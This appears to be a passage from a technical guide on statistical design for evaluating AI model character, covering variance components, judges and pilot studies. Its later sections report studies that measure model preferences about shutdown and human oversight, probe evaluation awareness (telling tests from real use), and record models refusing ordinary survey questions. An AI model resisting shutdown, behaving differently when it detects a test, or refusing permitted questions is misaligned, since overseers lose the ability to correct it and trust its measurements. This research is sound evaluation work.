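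With only five system messages, redrawing them as well is not a reliable fix, so a parametric bootstrap is usually better. The analyst simulates new sets of scores from the estimated components and refits the model to each set. This still depends on the original estimates, so a component estimated at zero stays at zero in every simulation.

Running more than one method can show that a result depends on the method. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) estimated the same coefficients with clustered standard errors, a bootstrap of whole clusters and a mixed-effects model. For responsiveness, the intervals from the first two methods excluded zero, but the mixed model's interval ran from −0.34 to 0.04. Another of the paper's mixed models did not converge.

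Simulation can also show what an analysis finds when there is nothing to find. For the warmth grid, the evaluator would:

1. Set the version gap to zero and keep the other estimated components.
2. Draw new random effects and run noise for a grid of the same shape, with the same cells missing.
3. Fit the same formula and save the gap, its standard error and any other figure the study will report.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the real results with the simulated ones.

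If the evaluator uses 1.96 as the threshold, roughly 100 of the 1,000 simulated gaps will look significant. The same check works for variance shares. If the estimator never goes below zero, its estimates will average above zero even when the true share is zero. For example, in Hung's simulations where question format had no effect, the share attributed to format still averaged 0.278.

aiEvalR illustrates its software by generating scores from known components and then estimating them, but its example includes only two models. A single estimate of the variance between two models could be close to or far from the true value by chance, so one successful simulation is little evidence that the method works, and the simulation needs many repeats.

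Real replies can also serve as a null. *Ask Which, Not How Good* generated two further sets of answers from each of 12 systems under identical settings, so the true difference within each pair was zero. It found false positives in 2.5% of comparisons. An evaluator can likewise collect version A's replies twice and analyse them as if they came from two versions. This can expose drift in the service or a fault in the scoring. It can't check whether the standard error accounts for interactions, because version A reacts to the bank's message the same way both times.

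### Yes-or-no scores

Some behaviours, such as admitting an error, are scored yes or no in each run. If the overall rate of yes scores is p, their total variance is p × (1 − p). An analysis can still divide that total between prompts and runs.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of right and wrong answers like this:

total variance = variance between questions' success rates + average variance within a question

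Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all ten wordings and another under five of the ten. The overall success rate is 75%, so the total variance is 0.1875. The two questions' success rates, 1 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.0625. The remaining 0.125 is variance within questions, and *Brittlebench* would attribute 67% of the total variance to the prompts.

On eight benchmarks with prompt changes such as typos, added spaces and paraphrases, this method attributed about half of the variance to the prompts for most open-weight models, and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits because each wording of each question was run only once, so they include run noise.

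The share also depends on which changes count as wordings. Across six benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4.

Romanou and colleagues analyse each model separately and combine the general effect of a typo with its effect on particular questions. If typos hurt two versions equally, the general effect cancels from the gap between them, so a share of one half does not mean that half of the gap comes from wording. A more relevant finding for comparing models is that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though this includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores.

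A generalized linear mixed model separates these sources in one analysis. It uses the same fixed and random terms as the warmth formula but applies them to the log-odds of a yes, ln(p/(1 − p)). In lme4, the analyst replaces `lmer` with `glmer` and adds `family = binomial`. The output has no separate run component because the probability of a yes in each cell already determines how much single outcomes vary.

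*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) tested this approach on simulated data and on 22 leading models across three benchmarks. The approach's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about how question difficulty varies, and the result holds when the statistical model is well specified. Some of those assumptions can be checked, which Keller and colleagues consider an advantage of the method.

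The models also averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. At that rate, the total variance of a single answer is about 0.14 in both sets. But NIST found that accuracy varied more between questions in the penguin set, while answers to the same question varied more in the fallacy set. Two model versions with equal candour rates could differ in the same way. One might always admit some kinds of error and never others, while the other might be unpredictable about all of them.

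### Log-odds and percentage points

An interaction can be present on one of the two scales and absent on the other. In this invented example, the score is the share of runs in which a version admits an error.

| System message | Version A | Version B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| Bank help desk | 95.0% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 1.0 |

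On the log-odds scale, B leads by the same amount under both messages, so there is no interaction. In percentage points, its lead is seven times as large for the general assistant. Both scales are valid, but the bank's customers experience the difference in percentage points, so an evaluator who fits the model in log-odds should convert the results before presenting them.

To estimate the rate over all prompts, each prompt's log-odds have to be converted to a rate before averaging. Suppose a version's log-odds average 2 over prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. Converting each prompt's log-odds and then averaging gives about 78%, whereas converting the average log-odds gives 88%, the rate on a typical prompt.

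Variance shares also depend on the scale. If versions and prompts each contribute a variance of 0.1 in log-odds around a rate of 50%, version accounts for half of the variance on that scale. It accounts for only about 2% of the variance in single yes-or-no outcomes, because nearly all of that variance is chance. A published share therefore means little to readers who don't know which scale it was computed on.

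Rates near 0% or 100% cause problems on both scales. In percentage points, the variance almost disappears. Two versions that admit errors 99% of the time will both look consistent, and prompts this easy can't show which is more candid. In log-odds, a rate of exactly 100% is infinite. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether they or the user had supplied a word. For one model, the outcomes were almost perfectly separated, which made its logistic regression coefficient unreliable.

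In such cases the raw counts should accompany the fitted model's estimates. If version B accepts shutdown in all 40 independent runs of one prompt, its true refusal rate on that prompt could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. A weak prior can keep the log-odds finite, but estimates near 0% or 100% will then depend partly on the prior.

Success rates can also cluster near 0% and 100%. Luettgau and colleagues found this in 11,650 attempts at tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models tended to either always pass or always fail a given task. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary more than an ordinary binomial model does, fit these results better.

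### Rating scales and standardised scores

Judge models often rate replies from 1 to 5, and the gap between 4 and 5 may be larger than the gap between 2 and 3. The Stanford AIMS Lab says that analysing such ratings as ordinary numbers is usually defensible if there are at least five categories with roughly even spacing. Otherwise, one can use a cumulative-link model, which treats each rating as a band on an underlying continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between bands. If a judge rarely gives a 5, the model sets a higher threshold for the top band instead of treating the replies as colder. Ranjan and colleagues used such a model for confidence ratings from 1 to 6. The R package ordinal can fit one to the warmth study's ratings, with the same random terms as lme4.

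Evaluators who combine different rating scales sometimes standardise the scores first, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If they do this separately for each combination of version and system message, every combination has a mean score of zero. The version, system-message and version × system-message components are then zero by construction, even if the versions differ.

Hung standardised scores within each combination of model and question format, because the formats produced scores in different units. The analysis therefore shows zeros for model, format and their interaction, with a warning that these zeros are not evidence about those sources. This standardisation was reasonable for a study of how models rank outcomes. To compare overall warmth, the evaluator should use one mean and one standard deviation for each rating scale, calculated over both versions together.

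## Choosing how many prompts, system messages and runs to use

A D study helps the evaluator choose how many prompts, system messages and runs to use within a budget. The evaluator runs a small crossed pilot, estimates the variance components from it, and puts them into the relative-error formula with different numbers of each. The budget should go where it reduces the largest error term fastest.

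Suppose a pilot gave the warmth variance components used so far: 4 for version, 9 for version × prompt, 6 for version × system message, 14 for the three-way interaction and 50 for run noise. The table shows five ways to allocate 100 replies per version and two ways to allocate 400.

| Prompts × system messages × runs | Version × prompt | Version × system message | Three-way | Run noise | Relative error | Generalizability coefficient |
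|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 100 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 | 0.50 | 29.50 | 0.12 |
| 100 × 1 × 1 | 0.09 | 6.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 6.73 | 0.37 |
| 50 × 2 × 1 | 0.18 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.82 | 0.51 |
| 20 × 5 × 1 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.29 | 0.64 |
| 10 × 10 × 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 2.14 | 0.65 |
| 20 × 5 × 4 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 1.915 | 0.68 |
| 20 × 20 × 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

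Run noise contributes 0.50 to every 100-reply design because the formula divides it by the total number of replies. Running one cell 100 times leaves all three interactions at full size. Using 100 prompts under one system message almost eliminates the version × prompt term but leaves the version × system-message term at 6. Even with unlimited prompts, that design could not exceed 4/(4 + 6), or 0.40.

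Adding a second system message halves the largest term, and using five reduces it to 1.20. Going from five to ten reduces it by another 0.60 but increases the prompt term by 0.45, because the budget then allows only ten prompts. With one run per cell, the best split makes the prompt and system-message terms equal, which here means about 12 prompts and 8 system messages.

The 20 × 5 and 10 × 10 designs have almost the same standard error, but the 10 × 10 design gives a more precise estimate of it because it uses more system messages. Satterthwaite's approximation gives about 5.7 degrees of freedom for the 20 × 5 design and about 10.4 for the 10 × 10 design, so the 95% margins of error on the version gap are about 5.3 and 4.6 points, respectively.

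At 400 replies, running each cell of the 20 × 5 design four times reduces only run noise, which was already small. Using the same number of replies to cover 20 system messages instead of five also reduces the largest term. With five system messages, the coefficient could not exceed 0.77, however many prompts and runs were used.

If new prompts cost no more than new runs, one run per cell is always the best choice in this formula. A new prompt reduces run noise as much as another run does, and it reduces the interactions with prompt too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* likewise found a single run best at every budget it examined. For MT-Bench questions scored by judge models, its best design was 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 calls, and 108 questions and 10 judges for 1,080. (The pilot itself still needs two.)

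Rules based only on run noise can leave the coefficient far below its target. *The Dice Roll Method* sets the number of runs at four times the residual variance divided by the variance between the things being compared, which gives a coefficient of 0.80 when run noise is the only error. For warmth, the rule gives 4 × 50/4, or 50 runs, but with one prompt and one system message the coefficient would be 0.12.

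### Messing's total evaluation error

The largest error term in the warmth example comes from system messages, but other tasks have other weak points. Messing's total evaluation error framework, from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, is a general method for finding them. Its mixed model for a single score is:

score = grand mean + temperature + judge + item + wording + item × wording + item × temperature + wording × temperature + item × judge + wording × judge + run

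An item is one test case. Temperature and judge are fixed effects, items and wordings are random effects, and the run term includes any three-way interactions. The statistical model describes one stage at a time, either the system's replies or the judge's scores. At the judging stage, an item is a prompt and its reply, and the wordings are versions of the judge's instruction.

The D-study formula gives the error variance of the average score. With a single temperature, the temperature interactions merge into the item and wording terms, which leaves:

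error variance = var(item)/n_i + var(wording)/n_w + var(item × wording)/(n_i × n_w) + var(item × judge)/(n_i × n_j) + var(wording × judge)/(n_w × n_j) + var(run)/(n_i × n_w × n_j × n_r)

Here n_i, n_w and n_j are the numbers of items, wordings and judges, and n_r is the number of runs per combination. If the claim extends to other judges, the error also includes var(judge)/n_j. This is an absolute error, so it includes main effects that would cancel in a comparison of two versions.

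Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. The design crossed 141 items with five prompt wordings, three temperatures, three judges and eight runs. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score and the item × judge interaction for another 16.7%, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

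For a single verdict, the sources of variance ranked differently, with item × judge effects accounting for 44% of the variance, run noise for 28% and differences between items for 18%. The ranking changes because the overall score averages item × judge effects over 423 item-judge pairs but averages the judges' general strictness over only three judges.

The same scores can also lead to different advice depending on whether the claim covers only the judges used or judges in general. In projections that treat the three judges as fixed, doubling the items reduces the error variance by 38.7%, while adding five runs reduces it by less than 0.1%. If the choice of judge counts as a source of error, adding judges helps most, followed by adding items.

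MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has an answer key and so needs no judge. Across 200 questions and three models, differences in question difficulty accounted for 43.4% of the variance of a single answer, the question × model interaction for 20.6%, run noise for 19.8%, and wording for 0.5%. Messing then compared a standard strategy with one that allocated the same number of calls according to the D study. At larger budgets, the D-study allocation had about half the typical error of the standard strategy, measured against accuracy from the answer key.

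Even the response format can change which variance component is largest. When judges rated political leaning from 1 to 5, differences between items made up 72.4% of the variance. When they compared two responses, run noise made up 31.4%, item × judge 29.7% and the choice of judge 20.7%. Using one judge instead of three would raise the error variance by 23% with ratings and by 101% with comparisons. An allocation chosen for one format would therefore be poor for the other, which is the main reason to run a pilot on the actual task.

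### Why more items can make an interval worse

An evaluator who skips the pilot and uses an ordinary confidence interval risks getting one that is too narrow, as Messing found on Chatbot Arena. The usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The added matches had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording, and it didn't account for how much the result would change with a different judge or wording.

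Messing simulated how omitting each source of variation makes intervals too narrow. The simulation gave wording, judge and temperature equally large effects, which exaggerates the problem for some tasks but makes it easy to see. The usual interval contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. Sampling and modelling several wordings raised coverage to about 52%, adding judges raised it to about 84%, and adding temperatures raised it to the intended 95%.

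Some published benchmarks have a version of this problem. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, reports intervals that reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard. The effect of the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also varies between models, much as the effect of a system message varies between versions. Messing estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 points. When the intervals also account for this interaction and the choice of tasks, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

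### When a shared judge's error cancels

When one judge scores both versions, its general strictness shifts both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the gap does change if the judge is stricter with one version than with the other. Scores from *CyclicJudge*, in which five models answered the MT-Bench questions and also judged the answers, show both effects.

| Judge | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude minus GPT |
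|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 7.96 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 9.06 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 7.91 | −0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.62 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.52 | +0.03 |

Gemini scored both models more than 1.6 points higher than Qwen did, but the gap between the two models was nearly the same under both judges. GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.76 points above Claude's, a much larger gap than any other judge gave. More questions would have measured GPT-5.2's preference more precisely but would not have removed it.

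Messing's decomposition does not include this interaction between the tested system and the judge, although the paper names it as a limitation. Of the judge terms, this one matters most for comparing versions. It adds var(version × judge)/n_j to the relative error whenever the claim extends beyond the judges in the study. If this component is 1 for warmth, then with one judge the 10 × 10 design's relative error rises from 2.14 to 3.14 and its coefficient falls from 0.65 to 0.56. The coefficient of a single-judge study could not exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80, however many prompts, system messages and runs it used.

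*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated this ceiling for MT-Bench questions rated from 0 to 5. It was 0.60 for nine judges that included a weak model and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current models alone. The ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable, so a study should list them.

A better scoring instruction can reduce the number of judges needed. Replacing the generic 0-to-5 instruction with MT-Bench's own template, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers cut the number needed for a coefficient of 0.80 from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the single-judge ceiling to 0.986, although this figure comes from only 11 systems of widely varying ability.

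That result seems to conflict with Messing's finding that judges disagree more when they compare two responses. But much of that disagreement was about how often to choose the second response, whatever it contained. A constant preference for one position cancels out if every pair appears in both orders. The direction of the preference is hard to predict. Messing's judges favoured the second position, while in *Ask Which, Not How Good* a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. The size of that advantage also varied between systems, so presenting the pairs in only one order could bias the measured gap between versions.

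An evaluator can use several judges without making more judge calls. *CyclicJudge* rotates them through a shuffled list of scenarios: the first judge scores the first scenario, the second judge scores the second, and so on. With five judge calls per scenario, a single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of repetitions, measured against the full panel's ranking. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored one reply, and to 20% when they rotated over five replies.

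An evaluator comparing versions should send both versions' replies from the same cell to the same judge, so that the judge's strictness cancels. Rotating five judges would reduce the assumed version × judge term from 1 to 0.2, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share. The judges also have to be different models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that using the same judge through two providers produced at most 5% as much disagreement as using distinct models.

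### How far to trust the pilot

A pilot usually identifies the largest variance component but estimates its size poorly. Messing used 30 items and three wordings from the political-leaning study (4,050 calls) to predict the error variance of the full 54,000-call design. The prediction was within 5.8% for comparisons but 25.5% too low for ratings. Both pilots ranked the main components correctly. This was an easy test, since the pilot data were a subset of the full data.

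Borrowing variance components from another model is riskier. When Messing simulated a noisy, cheaper model and used its components to plan a study of a leading model, the predicted error was off by 127% to 154%, although the top recommendation was still right about nine times in ten.

The version × system-message component is the hardest to estimate precisely. The earlier 400-reply grid has four degrees of freedom for this component. If that grid served as the pilot, an estimate of 6 would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 64, treating the other mean squares as exact. Running six releases through the grid, as suggested earlier, would narrow the interval to about 3 to 15.

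An uncertain pilot estimate can still support a choice between designs such as 20 × 5 and 10 × 10. If the component is 1, using ten system messages instead of five raises the standard error of the gap from 1.6 to 1.8. If the component is 64, it lowers the standard error from 5.3 to 4.0. Ten system messages is the safer choice because the possible decrease is much larger than the possible increase. An evaluator with a Bayesian model can also compare the two designs in every posterior draw and count how often each has the smaller standard error.

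A single unusual condition can also account for most of a variance component. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, query language accounted for 26.49% of the variance across eight languages, but only 5.07% after Żatuchin removed English. More than a third of the English answers received a negative score, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. The scoring model may be responsible, since its documented sentiment training included only English out of the eight languages. In a warmth pilot, the evaluator can check whether one system message has a similar effect by leaving out each in turn and recalculating the best design.

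A pilot can also mislead if its data are faulty. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that a cache initially returned 99.8% of its repeated judgments, which made run noise look like zero. The first edition of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs based on figures that turned out to be synthetic. With real data, five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but the coefficient for five versions of one question was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The corrected edition withdraws the fixed numbers and advises a pilot instead.

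### When a facet costs more than it returns

Replies are easy to generate, but people have to write the prompts and system messages. Adding either one system message or four prompts to the 20 × 5 design requires 20 more replies per version. Adding the system message lowers the relative error by 0.31, while adding the four prompts lowers it by 0.18. The system message is therefore the better choice unless it takes much longer to write than the four prompts. It also has to describe a genuinely different product.

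When the total number of replies is fixed, adding a facet leaves fewer replies for everything else. If the evaluator splits 100 replies per version among three temperatures and reports the gap at each, every gap is estimated from about 33 replies per version. With seven prompts and five system messages at each temperature, the standard error is about 2.9, compared with 2.1 for the 10 × 10 design at one temperature. Splitting the replies this way is worthwhile only if the claim has to cover all three temperatures.

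Having a second judge score every reply doubles the cost of scoring. In the warmth example it would lower the relative error by 0.5, but rotating two judges across the replies would reduce the version × judge term by the same amount at no extra scoring cost. If the version × judge component were 0.05 instead of 1, a second judge would hardly be worth the effort of setting up, even for rotation.

Another way to save money is to keep only the prompts that separate models well. *Ask Which, Not How Good* built a question set this way, and the variance between systems was about ten times as large as on MT-Bench. The interactions grew too, because the systems ranked in different orders on different selected questions. When the comparison included only ten leading models, their differences made up just 1.9% of the variance on that set. Prompts chosen because A and B differ on them will also exaggerate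 the gap on ordinary prompts, which is a problem for a claim about warmth in general.

The evaluator also needs to decide on the smallest gap that would matter. The 20 × 20 design has a standard error of 1.35 points, which is small enough to detect a 4-point gap comfortably. Doubling the number of prompts and system messages would lower the standard error to 0.91 points but take 1,600 replies per version. If a 2-point gap would not change anyone's decision about the release, the extra 1,200 replies per version would waste money.

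## How much of measured character belongs to the model: results from crossed studies

The warmth example assumed that version accounts for 2.7% of the variance in a single score. In published crossed studies, the model's share ranges from 0.3% to 51%, depending on what the researchers scored, which prompts they wrote and which models they compared.

Early studies of character in language models were narrower in scope. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, examined whether several models' questionnaire scores stayed stable over time. Repeating a questionnaire can show whether scores change, but only a design that crosses models with prompts can estimate how much of the variation comes from each.

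### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

The cleanest example concerns creativity rather than character. Jennifer Haase and colleagues, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models a standard creativity test that asks for uses of a plastic bottle. Each model answered each of ten prompts 100 times. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and fluency was the number of ideas in a reply.

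| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same 12,000 replies give two very different estimates of how much prompts matter. The prompts were written to improve the ideas, not to increase their number, so they had little effect on the count.

The prompt's main effect cancels in a comparison between models. With one prompt and one reply per model, the generalizability coefficient for originality would be 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1 + 10.6), or 0.64. For fluency it would be 0.54, because single replies vary so much in length. Averaging 100 replies to one prompt would raise the coefficient to 0.77 for originality and 0.82 for fluency.

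Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the share of variance in originality due to the prompt. This is narrow for an estimate based on ten prompts because they resampled only the replies, so the interval applies only to those ten. If the prompts are treated as a sample from a larger set, an interval based on nine degrees of freedom runs from about 21% to 66%, even if the other variance components are known exactly.

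Five of the prompts used a strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Four made small changes to the baseline prompt, including a paraphrase and some added typos, and originality stayed about the same. Most of the 36.4% therefore comes from the strategic prompts. By Messing's rule for interchangeable wordings, those prompts change the task, so the 36.4% does not estimate sensitivity to phrasing.

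The choice of prompt also affected how much the models differed. The variance between models was 0.112 under the "most creative person" prompt and 0.037 under the baseline. Grok 4.1 ranked first under the "most creative person" prompt but as low as 11th under others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second under all ten prompts.

### Preferences that change with the question format

Hung's study of AI preferences comes closer to measuring character, since its 15 outcomes include shutdown, criticism and human oversight. It tested eight models on each outcome in five question formats, five times per format. In one format, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts a choice it is about to make. In two others, the model collects points while the outcome attached to them intensifies, and the score is the level at which it stops. One of these describes the intensity in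 numbers and the other in words. In the last format, the model directly states an exchange rate between outcomes.

Hung standardised the scores within each model and format, so the object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes against one another. The model × outcome component (0.0279) is the part of the profile that stays the same across formats, while the model × format × outcome interaction (0.1963) is the part that changes with the format.

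format-dependent share = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences depends on how the researcher asks. In 200 simulations by Hung without a format effect, noise alone produced a share above 36.5% only 5% of the time and never above 44.2%. In the real data, the share stayed between 78% and 93% when any one format or any one model was left out.

The generalizability coefficient for a profile is 0.348 with five formats and five runs of each. Doubling the runs would raise it to only 0.378, but doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. With one format and one run, the coefficient is 0.051.

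Even 38 formats might not be enough if the new ones resembled the old ones. Averaged over all eight models, the choice and prediction formats ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points formats agreed well with each other (0.86). But the choice format's correlations with the two points formats were 0.01 and −0.29. Hung had to write the favourable wording for one of the points formats and concedes that a reversed scale could have produced the negative correlation. The main result holds without that format, so an error in it cannot explain the result.

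Acceptance of human oversight was the exception, with a coefficient of 0.894. The coefficient was 0.769 for attitudes to criticism, 0.746 for attitudes to the properties of a successor model, and only 0.305 for shutdown. It was estimated at zero for four outcomes, including weight deletion and memory across conversations.

This is encouraging for comparing versions on oversight, but 0.894 is the highest of 15 coefficients and comes from five models. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, without correcting for the selection of the highest coefficient. With five runs of a single format, the coefficient would fall to 0.63. It is based on how each model ranks oversight among its other preferences, so a high value means that the models differ consistently in that ranking, not that they accept oversight.

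### The models that dropped out

The format-dependent share and the coefficients describe only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung's analysis required a complete grid, which excluded Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a model that another company built from Llama's weights.

Scores were missing because Hermes reached the length limit in 32.4% of its responses and Claude refused 18.4% of the scored questions. Every exchange rate Claude did give was exactly zero, which leaves no ranking to analyse. Across all eight models, 71.9% of answers to the exchange-rate question were usable, compared with 92.3% when the model collected points under a verbal description, so a refusal rate from one format is a poor guide to the rate in another.

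Excluding these models could have biased the result in either direction. The five remaining models have similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Claude's profile has correlations with theirs of 0.13 to 0.54, so including it might have revealed more differences between models that hold across formats. But Claude's refusals and constant zeros are reactions to particular formats, so counting them would have raised the format-dependent share. A mixed-effects model could have used the remaining answers from all eight models, subject to the earlier caveat about refusals.

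The gaps also spoiled the comparison most relevant to versions, between Hermes and Llama, which share the same original weights and differ only in later training. Their profiles correlate at just 0.05. Later training could have reshaped preferences almost completely, but Hermes's profile may be mostly noise, since only 37.1% of its answers were usable and the profile correlates at no more than 0.26 with any other model's.

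### A trend whose direction depends on the framing

Researchers sometimes measure a disposition from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of from its replies. To measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, they record activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space, then score the model by how well that direction separates a further set of test prompts from real requests.

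Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks byte-identical and varied only the text that presented them as a test or as ordinary use. Crossing six test framings with six ordinary-use framings gave 36 probe directions for each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

One test framing tells the model that supervisors are watching the session. The correlation between model size and score depended on the text this framing was contrasted with. It was +0.94 when the text described an agent halfway through a live job, −0.82 when the text described a private chat with an ordinary person, and −0.02 when the text described a production service answering an app's requests. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

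Correlations over four models can easily be noise, so Noël repeatedly split the 400 scoring items in half and recalculated each framing's trend in each half. The trends from the two halves agreed well, with a reliability of 0.87 for the full set. The trends are therefore stable features of the framings. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the coefficient for one framing and one sample of items was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores imply, but the models in the Qwen2.5 data differed less. Published methods also leave open details such as which tokens to discard. When Noël added 12 defensible implementations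 as another facet, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

The 0.8% model share comes from four models in one family, and the coefficients for the other two families ranged up to 0.263. A more basic problem is that shuffling the labels that define a published direction still produced scores 70% to 116% as high as the published ones. The score may therefore barely measure evaluation awareness. If so, the small model share reflects a flaw in the measure and doesn't show how much the models differ.

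### System messages that assign a character

An operator can give a model a character in its system message, and several studies have compared the effect of that message with that of the model. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) crossed five models with five system messages, one neutral and four describing a utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate assistant. All 25 combinations answered questions and judged one another's answers against a written list of values. The system message explained 79% of the variance in the resulting scores and the model 21%.

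Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. The 21% attributed to the model supports this. However, their formula counts the interaction between model and system message as part of the system message's 79%, so that figure combines an effect shared across models with reactions specific to each model. An analyst comparing models would need separate estimates of the two.

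A smaller experiment in the same paper compares instructions with training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426 on a scale of how loving its answers were. It scored 1579 with a description of loving values in its system message and 1573 after fine-tuning on the same description. From the scores alone, a user could not tell whether the developer had changed the weights or the operator had changed the system message.

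Changing the user's questions can also change how models rank. Under default system messages, Grok 4 ranked fourth of five for kindness on questions from Reddit and second on prompts that volunteers wrote for an AI assistant. GPT-4.1 fell from third to fifth.

When the system message specifies a character in detail, the model may account for almost none of the variance in measured character. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned models characters with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The assigned character accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reported symptoms, the model for 0.3%, prompt wording for 0.5% and repeated conversations for 6.8%. Models could still differ noticeably when given the same character. For a character with moderate symptoms, observer ratings averaged 10.0 for Claude and 18.6 for GPT-5.1. Such differences barely affect the model's overall share because scores range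 so widely across the other characters.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs when the model played a patient. Without an assigned character, the models' scores spanned nearly the whole scale, mainly because the models differed from one another.

Milder changes to a system message also matter. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models. Each of their 30 system messages told the model to answer as a human being, using one of three tones and one of ten descriptions, such as "an average person" or "a world citizen". They also repeated one system message with ten seeds. For each model and question, they calculated:

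noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation over seeds + standard deviation over system messages) / standard deviation between models

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 scorable model-question pairs. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by no more than 0.11.

When the ratio is above 1, single answers are an unreliable way to tell the models apart, but their averages may still differ clearly. If the 30 system messages were independent draws, averaging over them would divide the standard deviation they cause by about 5.5. The real reduction would be smaller because the messages use only three tones. The ratio also includes shifts that all models share, which cancel when the models are compared.

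A model can change its answer often but only slightly. On the acceptability of homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under 25 of 29 alternative system messages, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale. Refusals were a more serious problem. Llama 3.1 8B declined that question and the one on abortion under every system message, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map.

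The task surrounding a question has a similar effect to a system message. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, ranging from small sums of money to nuclear war, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts (average correlation 0.96), but the implied exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

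That 0.96 looks hard to reconcile with Hung's near-zero correlations between formats. The difference is probably partly because any sensible ranking puts nuclear war at the bottom, whatever the context, while Hung's outcomes have no such obvious order. For the four outcomes about the model itself, such as avoiding shutdown, Mistral Small 4's correlation between two contexts fell as low as 0.40.

### Temperature

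There is less evidence on temperature, and most of it suggests a smaller effect than prompts have. When *LLMs Contain Multitudes* compared Llama 3.3 70B's country preferences at temperatures from 0 to 1, 8 of 150 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. Changing the task produced significant results in 22 of 60 tests.

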